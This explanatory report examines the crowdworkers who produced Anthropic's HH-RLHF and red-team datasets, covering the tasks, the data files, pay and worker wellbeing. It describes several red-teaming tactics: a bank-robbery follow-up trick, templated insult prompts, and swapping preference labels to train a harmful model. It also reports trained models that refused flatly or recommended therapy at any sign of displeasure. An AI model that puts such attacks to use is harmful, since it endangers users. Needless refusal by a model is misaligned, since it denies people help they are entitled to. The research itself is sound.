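# The crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF and red-teaming datasets

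## What the workers did and what Anthropic released

HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") is a public dataset of conversations between paid workers and AI language models. The AI company Anthropic began publishing it in 2022. The workers chatted with the models, chose between paired answers, and in many of the conversations tried to make a model say something harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that the dataset had more than 1,000 citations and had been used to train more than 200 models.

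Crowdworkers, who take short tasks or contract work through an online platform without becoming employees of the client, produced the data. Anthropic found them on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pays workers per completed task, and Upwork, a freelancing site where clients can pay by the hour. Two papers describe the work. The HH paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022), explains how Anthropic used the workers' choices to train an assistant. The red-team paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, August 2022), gives a fuller account of the adversarial work. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

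### From a choice to a trained model

The basic unit of the data is the comparison, one record of a worker choosing between two model responses at the same point in a conversation. Anthropic used comparisons to train a preference model, a language model that reads a conversation and gives its last response a score, $r$. Training pushes the score of the better response above the score of the worse one. The gap between two scores then gives a predicted probability that people would prefer response A to response B:

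$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant towards responses that score higher. Bai and colleagues also subtracted a very small penalty from the score when the assistant drifted from the starting model. The workers' choices therefore affect the assistant only through the preference model, which predicts what they would have chosen in conversations they never had.

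### A helpfulness conversation

In the helpfulness task, a worker writes to the model as an ordinary user might, with a question, a request for advice or text to edit. One example in Anthropic's longer instructions is a cat owner who has just got a dog and wants to know how to introduce the two animals.

The worker sees two responses and has to pick the more helpful and honest one. The instructions go through several answers to the dog-and-cat question. One links to a website the model made up, another cites an invented statistic about pet owners, and in a third the assistant talks about its own cats, dogs and son. The answer marked as great recommends a slow, controlled introduction, a safe space for each animal, and professional help if the problems become serious.

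Workers clicked one of a row of buttons to show which of two responses they preferred and how strongly. Anthropic advised them to choose a button near the middle when the responses were equally good or equally bad. Bai and colleagues kept only the comparisons in which the preference was stronger than the weakest setting, and gave those equal weight regardless of strength.

The response the worker picked became part of the conversation. The worker then wrote the next message and chose between two new responses. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The two responses could come from the same model or from different models, so Anthropic could also use the workers' choices to rank its models against each other.

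### The red-team task

The red-team interface looked much the same, but Anthropic asked workers to get the assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After the instructions and content warnings, the worker first wrote a short plan of attack. Ganguli and colleagues wanted the plan to encourage creativity and to keep each attack to a single topic. They also asked workers to avoid obvious profanity and offered optional example topics.

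The worker was then asked to talk with the model for about four turns. This was not a strict limit, and most conversations ran from one to four. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose the *more harmful* one, and the conversation continued from there. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on different topics, and the worker could then take another task. Anthropic assigned the models at random and didn't tell workers which one they had.

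Ganguli and colleagues had two reasons for asking workers to pick the more harmful response. Showing two responses per turn gave workers twice as many chances to catch bad behaviour, and each choice produced a labelled pair for the preference model. The HH paper adds that in early versions of the experiment, some workers got confused when they had to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful answer.

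Bai and colleagues describe a drawback of this choice. Each red-team conversation gets worse because it continues from the response that the worker found more harmful. The data therefore contain many examples of what a model should avoid and few of a sophisticated reply to someone who keeps pushing. A flat refusal scores well, and at one stage the trained models were recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the person out of it. They advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

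### Who decided what counted as helpful or harmful

The workers mostly decided for themselves what counted as good or harmful behaviour. Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training technique, not to define good behaviour, so they let workers use their own intuitions. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked set. Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined, calling it complex and subjective.

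Anthropic did give workers some guidance. The helpfulness instructions told them never to reward false statements and said the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness data will also reflect some judgments about harm. Anthropic also sent suggestions over Slack to a smaller group of workers it worked with regularly. For red teaming, it proposed tricks such as thanking the model for yesterday's advice on robbing a bank and asking for more. It also suggested treating factual errors on important questions as harmful. Two workers who clicked "more harmful" may therefore have had quite different things in mind, and the data doesn't show what each of them meant.

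### The comparison files

The HH paper sorts the comparisons into three tranches by the kind of model the workers talked to. Nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters ("52B"), the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Tranche | Models | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52B model trained to act as if it had just read examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 |
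| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model writes several responses, usually 16, and a preference model picks the best to show | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for some five weeks | 22,000 | none |

In the online phase, Upwork workers could also rewrite a response. Anthropic then paired the rewrite with the original instead of storing the usual pair. These comparisons between human-edited text and model text make up less than 10% of the online data.

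According to the README in Anthropic's GitHub repository, the public files include helpfulness comparisons from all three tranches but harmlessness comparisons from the base models only. This apparently leaves out the 2,000 harmlessness comparisons from rejection sampling. Chehbouni and colleagues likewise worked with 42,000 harmlessness conversations. Each line of the files has two texts, one labelled "chosen" and one "rejected". The README lists no worker number, platform, date or strength of preference, so nobody can tell from these files alone whether two comparisons came from the same person.

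### What "chosen" means

In the helpfulness files, "chosen" marks the response that the worker picked. Its meaning is less clear in the harmlessness files, because workers picked the *more* harmful response and the README says only that the format is the same.

In the harmlessness data, "chosen" probably marks the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues trained the preference model to score the "better" item higher, and Ganguli and colleagues trained theirs to predict which response the workers found less harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues also treat "chosen" as the less harmful response in their audit. If so, Anthropic flipped the label, and the response that the worker clicked appears as "rejected". This is an inference from several sources, and Anthropic does not state it. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) offers mild support. It reports 221 offensive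 words in rejected responses against 139 in chosen ones, and 779 harmful words against 616, but it does not count the harmlessness data separately from the rest of HH-RLHF.

Later users of the data have sometimes misdescribed the task. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) states that the crowdworkers chose "the more harmless of a pair", but Anthropic asked them to choose the more harmful response. The error probably doesn't matter for training a model, since the released data reverses the workers' choice and labels the less harmful response "chosen". It matters more to anyone studying the workers, because only the final pair in a record is reversed. The assistant's earlier turns are still the responses that workers picked as more harmful.

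### The red-team transcripts

The red-team paper came with a separate file of 38,961 attacks. They cover three model sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types: a plain language model, one prompted with examples of good behaviour, one with rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF. The prompted 52B model accounts for 17,739 attacks, about 46%, while each of the other eleven combinations of size and type has between 1,151 and 3,081. Ganguli and colleagues needed the extra attacks because they used comparisons from them to train the harmlessness preference model. The rejection-sampling and RLHF models both depended on that preference model, so its training data had to come from attacks on the prompted model.

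These records are much richer than the comparisons:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `transcript` | The text of the conversation |
| `task_description` | The worker's short description of the attack |
| `rating` | The worker's own rating of success, 0 to 4 |
| `min_harmlessness_score_transcript` | The preference model's score for the assistant's most harmful turn |
| `task_description_harmlessness_score` | The preference model's score for the attack description |
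| `num_params`, `model_type` | Size and type of the model under attack |
| `red_team_member_id` | An arbitrary number for the worker, from 0 to 318 |
| `is_upworker` | True for Upwork, false for MTurk |
| `tags` | Up to six topic labels, for a random sample of 1,000 attacks |

Upwork workers added the tags in a later review task, in which they read and rated other people's attacks on two of the four model types.

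The red-team transcripts include worker numbers but omit the response that the worker rejected at each step. The comparison data include both responses but don't identify the worker. Because the harmlessness comparisons came from red-team attacks, a researcher could in principle match text across the two files and attach worker numbers to some of those pairs, though not to the helpfulness pairs. Anthropic lists no shared key that would make this easy.

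Before releasing the transcripts, Anthropic filtered them for personal information, using text patterns for things like street addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Ganguli and colleagues had found a cluster of 916 attacks meant to extract such details. The models invented some of the details they produced, including a nonexistent address, but others were hard to verify, so Anthropic removed everything the filter matched. It warns that some personal information may remain. The paper gives 38,961 as both the number of attacks collected and the number released, so it is unclear how many conversations the filter removed.

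### Why Anthropic published the data

The helpfulness comparisons were already on GitHub when the HH paper appeared in April 2022, and Bai and colleagues promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Ganguli and colleagues collected the red-team attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, and Anthropic released the transcripts in August. The web page *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022), which announced the paper and the dataset, is dated 22 August. Anthropic hosts the transcripts but does not maintain them or plan to correct them.

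The HH paper has a section on alignment data, meaning data that express how people want AI systems to behave, as a public good. Bai and colleagues argue that researchers should not decide alone how these systems should behave, and that private companies currently make such decisions opaquely and under the influence of people with a financial stake. They suggest that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build these datasets with a wider set of participants. They also argue that safety research needs shared data so that others can check results. Because companies sometimes cite user privacy as a reason for secrecy, Bai and colleagues propose keeping alignment data separate from commercial data, which hiring crowdworkers roughly achieves.

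Bai and colleagues go further and write that the case against releasing language models, which people can use for harm, does not seem to apply to alignment data. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion of broader impacts a page later, which notes that anyone who can optimise for "harmless" can "flip the sign" and get a harmful system. Labelled pairs make this very easy, because someone only has to swap the two labels in each pair.

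In August, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* treated the danger as real. Its first reason against releasing the data is that people could use it to train harmful agents. It also lists harm to readers of offensive text, errors in the personal-information filter, weaknesses that attackers could exploit in deployed systems, and bad press for Anthropic. It cites GPT-4chan as a warning. An independent researcher trained that model on posts from an abusive message board and deployed it that same year.

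Ganguli and colleagues favored release partly because they wanted to strengthen a norm of sharing red-team findings, and an earlier, much smaller public dataset of this kind had proved useful. Others could use the attacks to build safety classifiers or automate red teaming. Many researchers could not afford to collect such data themselves, since the crowdwork alone had cost at least \$60,000 and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Anthropic added in a policy memo that September, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, that it hoped openness would help developers find harmful outputs before deployment.

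Before deciding whether to release the transcripts, the team consulted academic experts and one representative from each of three companies with deployed language models. Those consulted generally favoured release. The team published the transcripts but not the preference model that had scored them. Ganguli and colleagues still felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred to discuss the question in a neutral forum.

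## What the papers report about selection and pay

Bai and colleagues first invited MTurk workers in the United States with the Masters qualification, a status that Amazon gives to some workers and that clients can require. They also tried the general MTurk population and workers in other countries. Spot-checks suggested that these workers' conversations were considerably worse, but the team made no systematic comparison.

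About 20 workers had produced around 80% of the data, so the researchers next assessed only those 20, though they also banned a small number of workers whose data was very poor. They read the conversations for sophistication and variety, and the workers who did well became "select" workers, whom Anthropic kept on throughout the research. Anthropic then hired more people through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

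The select group had about 30 people, roughly half from each platform. Anthropic regularly sent them high-priority tasks and talked with them every day on Slack. It announced new work and discussed difficult cases there, and workers reported bugs. A second group of MTurk workers, from the same Masters population, mostly received red-team tasks on a less regular schedule.

The workforce kept changing during the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, which makes it harder to tell how much of the later models' progress came from the training method. They also suspect that workers who had done the task many times moved to more esoteric conversations because Anthropic discouraged repetition.

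### Why Anthropic judged the writing

Clients often check labelling work with "golden" labels, which their own researchers carefully prepare for a small set of items. They mix those items into everyone's work and give some of the other items to several workers. They can then score workers on how often their answers match the golden labels and other workers' answers, which gives workers a reason to answer as the researchers would.

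In open conversation, it was hard to score workers on the same items because each wrote their own side of the dialogue. Anthropic tried having workers review each other's conversations, rating each pair of responses and the conversation as a whole. But agreement between a conversation's writer and its reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Choosing between two responses gets harder as a conversation gets more sophisticated, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement could have removed some of the workers Anthropic most wanted to keep. The models also changed often, which made the scores harder to interpret.

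Bai and colleagues therefore judged workers by their writing. They conjectured that workers who wrote well and had more interesting conversations would also be better judges of the responses. Writing was also easier to check, since a researcher could assess it by reading a few dialogues.

The conjecture is plausible, but one of Anthropic's results is some evidence against it. The team considered using workers' performance as reviewers to estimate how well they wrote conversations, but found that the reviewing scores agreed poorly with its spot-checks of their conversations. If good writers were reliably good judges, the two should have matched better. The reviewing scores were noisy, though, which may explain the mismatch.

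Informal checks like these are common. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who had posted AI-related tasks on crowdwork platforms, 46 of them on MTurk. Some of these clients used their own golden labels to score workers, some took the majority answer as correct, and several went by gut feeling. Rothschild and colleagues object that clients apply such checks inconsistently and have little evidence that the checks measure what they are meant to. That seems a fair criticism of Anthropic's spot-checks too, since Bai and colleagues name the qualities they looked for but give no scoring scheme that another team could use.

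### The Masters qualification

Amazon describes Masters workers vaguely, as people who have completed thousands of tasks to a high standard, and it charges clients extra to hire only them. The clients whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this was worth the money. One concluded from a cost analysis that Masters workers were cheaper overall because their results were so much better. Another dropped the requirement after reading on a forum that a mix of other filters would find equally good people. A third avoided it because Masters workers seemed like an elite, and the project needed a broad range of annotators.

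For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed MTurk workers in the United States. They collected 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. Respondents called the Masters qualification unreasonable more often than any other filter that clients use (55.9%). One worker said that nobody had received it since 2019 and called it the biggest barrier for newer workers. Huang and colleagues advise clients not to use it.

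If that date is right, all the Masters workers Anthropic recruited had joined MTurk by 2019, and anyone newer could take part only through Upwork or Anthropic's trials with the general population. The Masters requirement may well have improved the writing, but it also means the MTurk workers in these datasets were probably more experienced than MTurk workers in general, and their earnings and speed may not have been typical.

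### The red-team workers and their rates

Ganguli and colleagues count 324 red-team workers, 307 from MTurk and 17 from Upwork, all in the United States. The public transcripts have ID numbers for only 319 workers, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Anthropic paid between \$7.50 and \$9.50 for each task of five conversations on MTurk. It paid \$20 an hour on Upwork, which Ganguli and colleagues elsewhere call a minimum. Anthropic frequently gave MTurk workers bonuses when they had technical problems. It also raised the MTurk rate for conversations with rejection-sampling models after workers pointed out that these models were slower.

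These dollar figures cover only the red-team work and the later review task. Neither paper gives a rate for the helpfulness task, which produced about 118,000 comparisons. The only information about pay for that work is a general statement about the minimum wage.

### "Significantly above" or "at or above"

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that they had tried to pay all workers "significantly above" California's minimum wage, which was \$15 an hour that year. In August, Ganguli and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's MTurk rates were "at or above" that minimum.

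The August claim comes with a calculation. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could complete at least two tasks an hour, and two tasks paid \$15 to \$19. Everything depends on the time per task:

| Time for five conversations | Hourly pay at \$7.50 a task | Hourly pay at \$9.50 a task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | \$22.50 | \$28.50 |
| 30 minutes | \$15.00 | \$19.00 |
| 40 minutes | \$11.25 | \$14.25 |
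| 60 minutes | \$7.50 | \$9.50 |

At the lower rate, a worker who needed more than 30 minutes earned less than California's minimum wage. At the higher rate, the threshold was 38 minutes. Thirty minutes allows six minutes per conversation. In a four-turn attack, the worker wrote a plan and four messages, read eight responses and gave a rating. A practised worker could probably do this in six minutes, but someone who thought carefully about each attack might not. Anthropic also encouraged workers to take breaks between sessions, which the MTurk rate did not cover.

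"Could complete at least 2 tasks an hour" might describe nearly everyone, a typical worker, or a pace that the researchers thought reasonable. Ganguli and colleagues published no distribution of task times, and the released transcripts don't include times, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how many people earned less than \$15 an hour.

The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because Bai and colleagues describe an aim for every kind of task, while Ganguli and colleagues describe the result for red teaming. The Upwork rate of \$20 was a third above the minimum, which most people would call significant. But Bai and colleagues wrote "all workers", and an MTurk worker who did two \$7.50 tasks an hour earned exactly the minimum. The published figures fit "at or above" better, and even that holds only if MTurk workers did at least two tasks an hour.

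### Checking the total

Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdwork at "at least \$60K", and the rates can be checked against this. The 38,961 attacks make about 7,792 tasks of five conversations:

$$7{,}792 \times \$7.50 \approx \$58{,}000 \qquad 7{,}792 \times \$9.50 \approx \$74{,}000$$

The stated total falls near the bottom of this range, so it is consistent with the rates. The calculation is rough because it applies the MTurk rate to every attack, although Upwork workers were paid by the hour, and it leaves out bonuses and any platform fees.

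However, the match does not establish hourly pay. The workers would have worked about 3,900 hours in total if every task took 30 minutes and about 5,200 hours if every task took 40 minutes, but Anthropic's bill for the MTurk tasks would have been the same.

### How paying per task rewarded speed

An MTurk worker could raise their hourly pay only by finishing tasks faster. Someone who completed five conversations in 15 minutes earned at least \$30 an hour, twice as much as someone who took 30 minutes.

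Ganguli and colleagues report that some workers reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and kept changing X and Y. These workers produced many attacks with little thought about whether each one was useful. Ganguli and colleagues attribute such strategies to the incentive to complete more tasks in the time available, and they warn that many of the template attacks are redundant. They don't say how many template attacks there are, so the total of 38,961 attacks overstates the number of distinct ideas by an unknown amount.

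The select workers were split about equally between MTurk and Upwork, but in a typical week the MTurk workers produced 80–85% of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues say this was because MTurk workers chose to take on more work and their pay encouraged quicker conversations. They found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations with Upwork's hourly pay. Trust and safety professionals whom Anthropic consulted also advised paying workers for the time they spent, and Anthropic did so for the review task.

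A higher rate per task would not necessarily have solved this. One worker told Huang and colleagues that extremely high pay makes people rush, because they want to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them all. Minimum completion times don't work well either, since 41.5% of respondents in the same survey said they fill the required time by doing other things.

### What other MTurk workers earned

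A widely quoted figure for MTurk earnings, about \$2 an hour, comes from *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017). The study used 3.8 million task records from 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plugin that logged when they started and finished each task. The median worker earned between \$1.77 and \$2.11 an hour, depending on how the researchers counted working time. Only about 4% averaged more than the federal minimum wage of \$7.25.

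The logs run from September 2014 to January 2017, ending almost five years before Anthropic's red teaming began. In 2023, Huang and colleagues still cited the study's \$1.77 median as what MTurk workers earn. The workers in the sample also chose to install a tool for tracking their pay, and Hara and colleagues had no demographic data on them. Some may have lived outside the United States, unlike Anthropic's workers.

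Unpaid time partly explains the low median. Workers in the logs spent about 144,000 hours on tasks, including nearly 46,000 hours (32%) on tasks they started but never submitted. They spent about 4,600 more hours between tasks. Rejected work mattered much less, accounting for 0.7% of the hours with a known outcome. The 32% may be too high, because the plugin could not detect whether someone was working on an open task or had walked away from it. But *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) cites a later plugin study in which Toxtli and colleagues similarly found that MTurk workers spent nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks.

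Anthropic's tasks were unusually long for MTurk. The median task that workers submitted in the logs took 41 seconds, while five red-team conversations took perhaps half an hour. Longer tasks mean workers spend less time looking for the next one, but a worker who gave up on an Anthropic task after 20 minutes could lose much more than one who abandoned a typical MTurk task.

More recent evidence on MTurk pay is more favourable. Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, surveyed 4,094 American MTurk workers. They randomly sampled workers at different levels of experience, because first-come, first-served surveys mostly reach the most active people. Respondents said it was possible to earn more than \$10 an hour, and that they would not give up MTurk's flexibility for less than \$25 an hour. The researchers acknowledge that asking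 what people *can* earn may push the answers up. They also disclose that they all worked for CloudResearch, a company that helps clients run studies on MTurk, which gives them an interest in a favourable answer. They list earlier estimates of about \$5 an hour in 2015 and at least \$5.70 in a later analysis, so the \$2 figure was already at the low end.

Huang and colleagues asked respondents for the lowest rate at which they would accept a task. The median answer was \$12 an hour and the mean was \$13.72. The researchers recommend paying around \$15.

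| Source | Period | What the figure measures | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hara and colleagues | 2014–2017 | Median worker's earnings, including time on unsubmitted tasks | 1.77–2.11 |
| Hara and colleagues | 2014–2017 | Median client's payment for submitted tasks | 4.57 |
| Hara and colleagues | 2014–2017 | Mean client's payment for submitted tasks | 11.58 |
| Moss and colleagues | Published 2023 | What workers said it was possible to earn | More than 10 |
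| Huang and colleagues | Published 2023 | Lowest rate workers would accept, median and mean | 12 and 13.72 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 2021–2022 | Anthropic's MTurk rate at two tasks an hour | 15–19 |

Anthropic's \$15 is better compared with what other clients paid than with the \$2 median. The \$15 is what one client paid for time on its tasks, while the \$2 is what workers averaged across many clients, including unpaid hours. In the logs of Hara and colleagues, the median client paid \$4.57 an hour for submitted work. The mean was \$11.58, but many of the tasks came from clients who paid little.

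By that standard Anthropic paid well. Even someone who took a full hour over a \$7.50 task earned more than the median client had paid a few years earlier. At two tasks an hour, the pay also exceeded the minimum that most workers in Huang and colleagues' survey would accept. Clients had no legal duty to pay this much, because MTurk treats workers as contractors, whom the minimum wage doesn't cover. Many clients set their rates with less care. Of the 52 clients whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed, 11 picked an amount more or less arbitrarily, and only three described running a formal pilot with workers to see how long a task took.

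The comparison cannot show what Anthropic's workers earned per hour of their whole working day. A worker who spent a third of the day on unpaid searching and abandoned tasks, and the rest on red-team tasks at \$15 an hour, would have averaged \$10 an hour. That is well below California's minimum wage, even though Anthropic would have met that minimum for every hour spent on its own tasks.

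## What surveys and interviews show about wellbeing

Ganguli and colleagues worried that red teaming could harm the people doing it. While designing the work, they read research on content moderation and informally interviewed trust and safety professionals, who handle abuse and harmful content at technology companies. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks.

The safeguards covered two groups of workers. Attackers, mostly on MTurk, wrote the red-team conversations. Reviewers, all from Upwork, later read, rated and tagged a sample of them.

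### The safeguards

Both groups got warnings before they started. The instructions described the work, explained why Anthropic wanted the data, and listed the kinds of content workers might see.

Attackers could also pick their own topics, so nobody had to write about a subject they found upsetting. Anthropic told them to stay within their personal risk tolerance. But they could not control what the model wrote back, and they had to read each pair of responses closely enough to pick the more harmful one.

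One interviewee recommended "resilience plans", which combine wellness routines with limits on the work. So Anthropic suggested that workers take a walk, have a cup of tea and a chat with a friend, practise mindfulness, set a schedule to limit their exposure, and alternate this work with less harmful tasks. It recommends similar precautions to anyone who reads the published transcripts.

MTurk attackers earned a fixed rate per task, so following this advice cost them money. Taking a ten-minute walk after a 30-minute task that paid \$7.50 cut their hourly pay from \$15 to \$11.25.

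Research on content moderators also supported the interviewees' advice to pay workers for their time. Ganguli and colleagues cite Das, Dang and Lease, who note that strict quotas add to the stress of working with harmful material. Anthropic explained that the platforms' features allowed it to follow this advice for the review task. But it could presumably have paid for breaks or slower work on MTurk too, through the bonuses it already gave for technical problems.

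Anthropic considered the review task potentially riskier, because reviewers read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. It therefore built a preview into the interface, which showed reviewers a sample of the harmful text and let them skip the conversation or read all of it.

Anthropic also limited this task to Upwork workers, with whom it had a closer relationship. The interviewees had stressed that workers need people who can support them, and the Upwork group shared a Slack channel with the research team. There they could ask questions, swap interesting dialogues and talk about things other than work. Anthropic had also invited its select MTurk workers to Slack, but they were few compared with the 307 MTurk workers on the red team.

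| Safeguard | MTurk attackers | Upwork attackers | Reviewers (Upwork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Free choice of topic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suggested breaks and routines | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Preview with an option to skip | No | No | Yes |
| Pay by time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Slack contact with researchers | Select workers | Yes | Yes |
| Reported wellbeing survey | No | No | Yes |

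The MTurk attackers, who made up about 95% of the red team, had the least protection. They got mostly information and advice, and had to act on the advice in their own time. The list of safeguards doesn't mention counselling for anyone. Ganguli and colleagues say the research community still has to work out how to protect a red team.

### The survey of reviewers

Anthropic's wellbeing survey asked reviewers to rate how much the tasks they had just completed made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The emotions came from a short form of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a standard psychological questionnaire that researchers had already used with content moderators. Reviewers could also leave comments.

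The survey was optional. Anthropic planned to send it after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, but a researcher had to post it by hand on Slack, and the responses were sporadic. Fifteen people submitted 49 responses.

The averages below are the published ones. The last column multiplies each by 49 to recover the approximate number of points behind it.

| Feeling | Average (0–4) | Approximate total points |
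|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 | 85 |
| Active | 1.33 | 65 |
| Alert | 1.02 | 50 |
| Determined | 0.98 | 48 |
| Inspired | 0.92 | 45 |
| Upset | 0.31 | 15 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 | 12 |
| Nervous | 0.24 | 12 |
| Afraid | 0.24 | 12 |
| Hostile | 0.16 | 8 |

The low average ratings for negative feelings are evidence that most reviews did not leave people distressed. If half the responses had reported even mild upset, the average would have been at least 0.5.

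But Ganguli and colleagues published only averages, which don't show how the upset was distributed. Fifteen points could come from fifteen responses of 1 and 34 of 0, or from three responses of 4 (the maximum), one of 3 and 45 of 0. In the first case the job was slightly unpleasant, but in the second it left someone very upset on at least three occasions, and a responsible employer would want to know who it was.

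The 49 responses came from fewer than 49 people, since each reviewer answered about three times on average. A few enthusiastic reviewers may have answered far more often, and anyone who disliked the work could stop answering or stop reviewing. The responses were de-identified, which probably made it easier to be honest. Anthropic had wanted to measure effects over time, but de-identification makes it hard to follow one person's mood.

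It is also unclear how much material the reviewers had read when they answered. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks, for a total of 3,000 reviews. The original schedule of one survey per 100 reviews would have produced at most 30 responses, but Anthropic received 49. Some responses must have come earlier than scheduled, unless the reviewers did more work than the paper describes.

The survey questions were about the tasks a reviewer had just finished, so they could easily miss burnout and intrusive memories, which can build up over weeks.

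### Did the red team enjoy the work?

In their introduction, Ganguli and colleagues write that people on the red team "*enjoyed*" the experiments and cared about the goal of reducing harm from AI. Later they say, based on "surveys and informal feedback", that attackers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. The only wellbeing survey they describe was for reviewers.

Even for reviewers, the ratings are weak evidence of enjoyment. None of the ten words means "happy" or "amused". "Attentive", "active" and "alert" had the highest averages, but they could equally describe someone concentrating on an unpleasant job. "Inspired" is probably the closest to enjoyment, and it had the lowest average of the five positive words, less than a quarter of the way up the scale.

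The comments are better evidence. One reviewer called the tasks "so fun", another was happy to do more, and a third loved being part of a team that was improving the AI. There is no reason to think they were lying, but they were writing to a client who paid well and could offer them more work, and the researchers chose which comments to publish.

The claim is weakest for the 307 MTurk attackers. Some reviewers may also have been attackers, since 17 members of the red team came from Upwork, but Upwork workers had better conditions than most of the team, with hourly pay and daily contact with the researchers. Even if they enjoyed the work, an MTurk worker hurrying through five conversations for \$7.50 may not have.

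Anthropic gave the red team a demographic questionnaire, which 115 people completed. Only 17 attackers came from Upwork, so at least 98 of the respondents must have come from MTurk. Little is known about the MTurk workers, and Anthropic could have asked many of them about their mood by adding a few questions to this questionnaire.

The most active attackers probably also had more exposure than the reviewers. About 50 workers produced around 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or roughly 620 each. The 15 reviewers completed 3,000 reviews, or about 200 each. Attackers chose their topics and some relied on repetitive templates, so 620 attacks were not necessarily three times as upsetting as 200 reviews. But if harm accumulates with exposure, these 50 workers were the most important people to survey.

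Many attackers returned to do more tasks, which is some evidence that they found the work tolerable, but people who needed the money would probably have returned anyway. Those who hated the work and left after a task or two would appear in the data only as workers with few attacks, just like those who got bored or found something better paid.

### Consent and ethics review

Workers had to agree to the terms of the task before starting. Anthropic told attackers that it would use the data for research on making AI models less harmful, and that it might publish their transcripts without attribution. It also warned them not to reveal their own personal information. This disclosure was fairly full and covered the later release.

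Anthropic gave the reviewers a narrower notice. According to the datasheet, a standard questionnaire about the dataset at the end of the red-team paper, Anthropic told them that it might release *aggregate statistics* about the transcripts. It then published the reviewers' topic tags, up to six for each of 1,000 individual attacks, which are not really aggregate statistics. The practical risk to the reviewers seems small, since the files don't identify who added which tag.

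Withdrawing consent was harder. The datasheet's only answer to whether participants could revoke their consent later is that they could contact the research team by email, Slack and other means. It describes no procedure for removing someone's conversations. Removal after August 2022 would have had limited effect, because others could already have downloaded the files.

Ganguli and colleagues call their ethics review informal and internal. It consisted of the reading and interviews described above, trials in which staff attacked the models and reviewed conversations themselves, and repeated changes to the interface. In their account of the review, they do not mention an institutional review board, the kind of committee that checks research on human subjects at universities.

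The researchers who needed the data also judged whether collecting it was safe. Liane Lovitt, who co-led the project, conducted the interviews, literature review and surveys. Staff who have done the task themselves know things about it that an outside committee would not, but an outside reviewer might well have asked why the wellbeing survey left out most of the workforce.

This arrangement was not unusual. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) note that much crowdwork of this kind takes place inside companies and is not subject to review boards. They add that some companies do have their own accredited boards, while others hire an external board or work with a university.

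### Studies of similar work

Later research offers only indirect evidence on what Anthropic's survey left out. The two studies below are based on interviews with people in related jobs, and nothing identifies those people as workers for Anthropic. The studies also share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied what they call "responsible AI content work", which includes content moderation, data labelling and red teaming. Between June and August 2023, they collected 67 survey responses and interviewed 22 workers. They recruited survey respondents through technology companies, the firms that supply those companies with workers, and personal referrals. They then tested their recommendations in workshops with 14 participants.

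The workers described four broad kinds of problem: outsiders misunderstood the job, the tools and performance metrics were inadequate, employers provided too little support, and there were few ways to build a career. Harmful material is therefore only part of what makes such work hard. A content warning can correct a false impression of the job, but it doesn't fix bad performance metrics or improve career prospects.

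Only nine of the 67 survey respondents did any red teaming, and four of those did nothing else. Seven of the interviewees did some. Almost all the survey respondents were full-time employees or full-time contractors, whereas Anthropic's MTurk workers took tasks one at a time. An employee may have a manager, a counselling service and colleagues nearby, but an MTurk worker can drop a distressing task without resigning from a job.

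Zhang and colleagues caution against assuming either that red teaming affects people the same way content moderation does or that it affects them differently. Earlier research on people who handle harmful content reports burnout, secondary trauma and post-traumatic stress. Unlike moderators, who read what others have written, red teamers have to invent the abuse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that acting against one's own values might cause a different kind of strain, and compare it with the moral conflicts of actors, military interrogators and ethical hackers.

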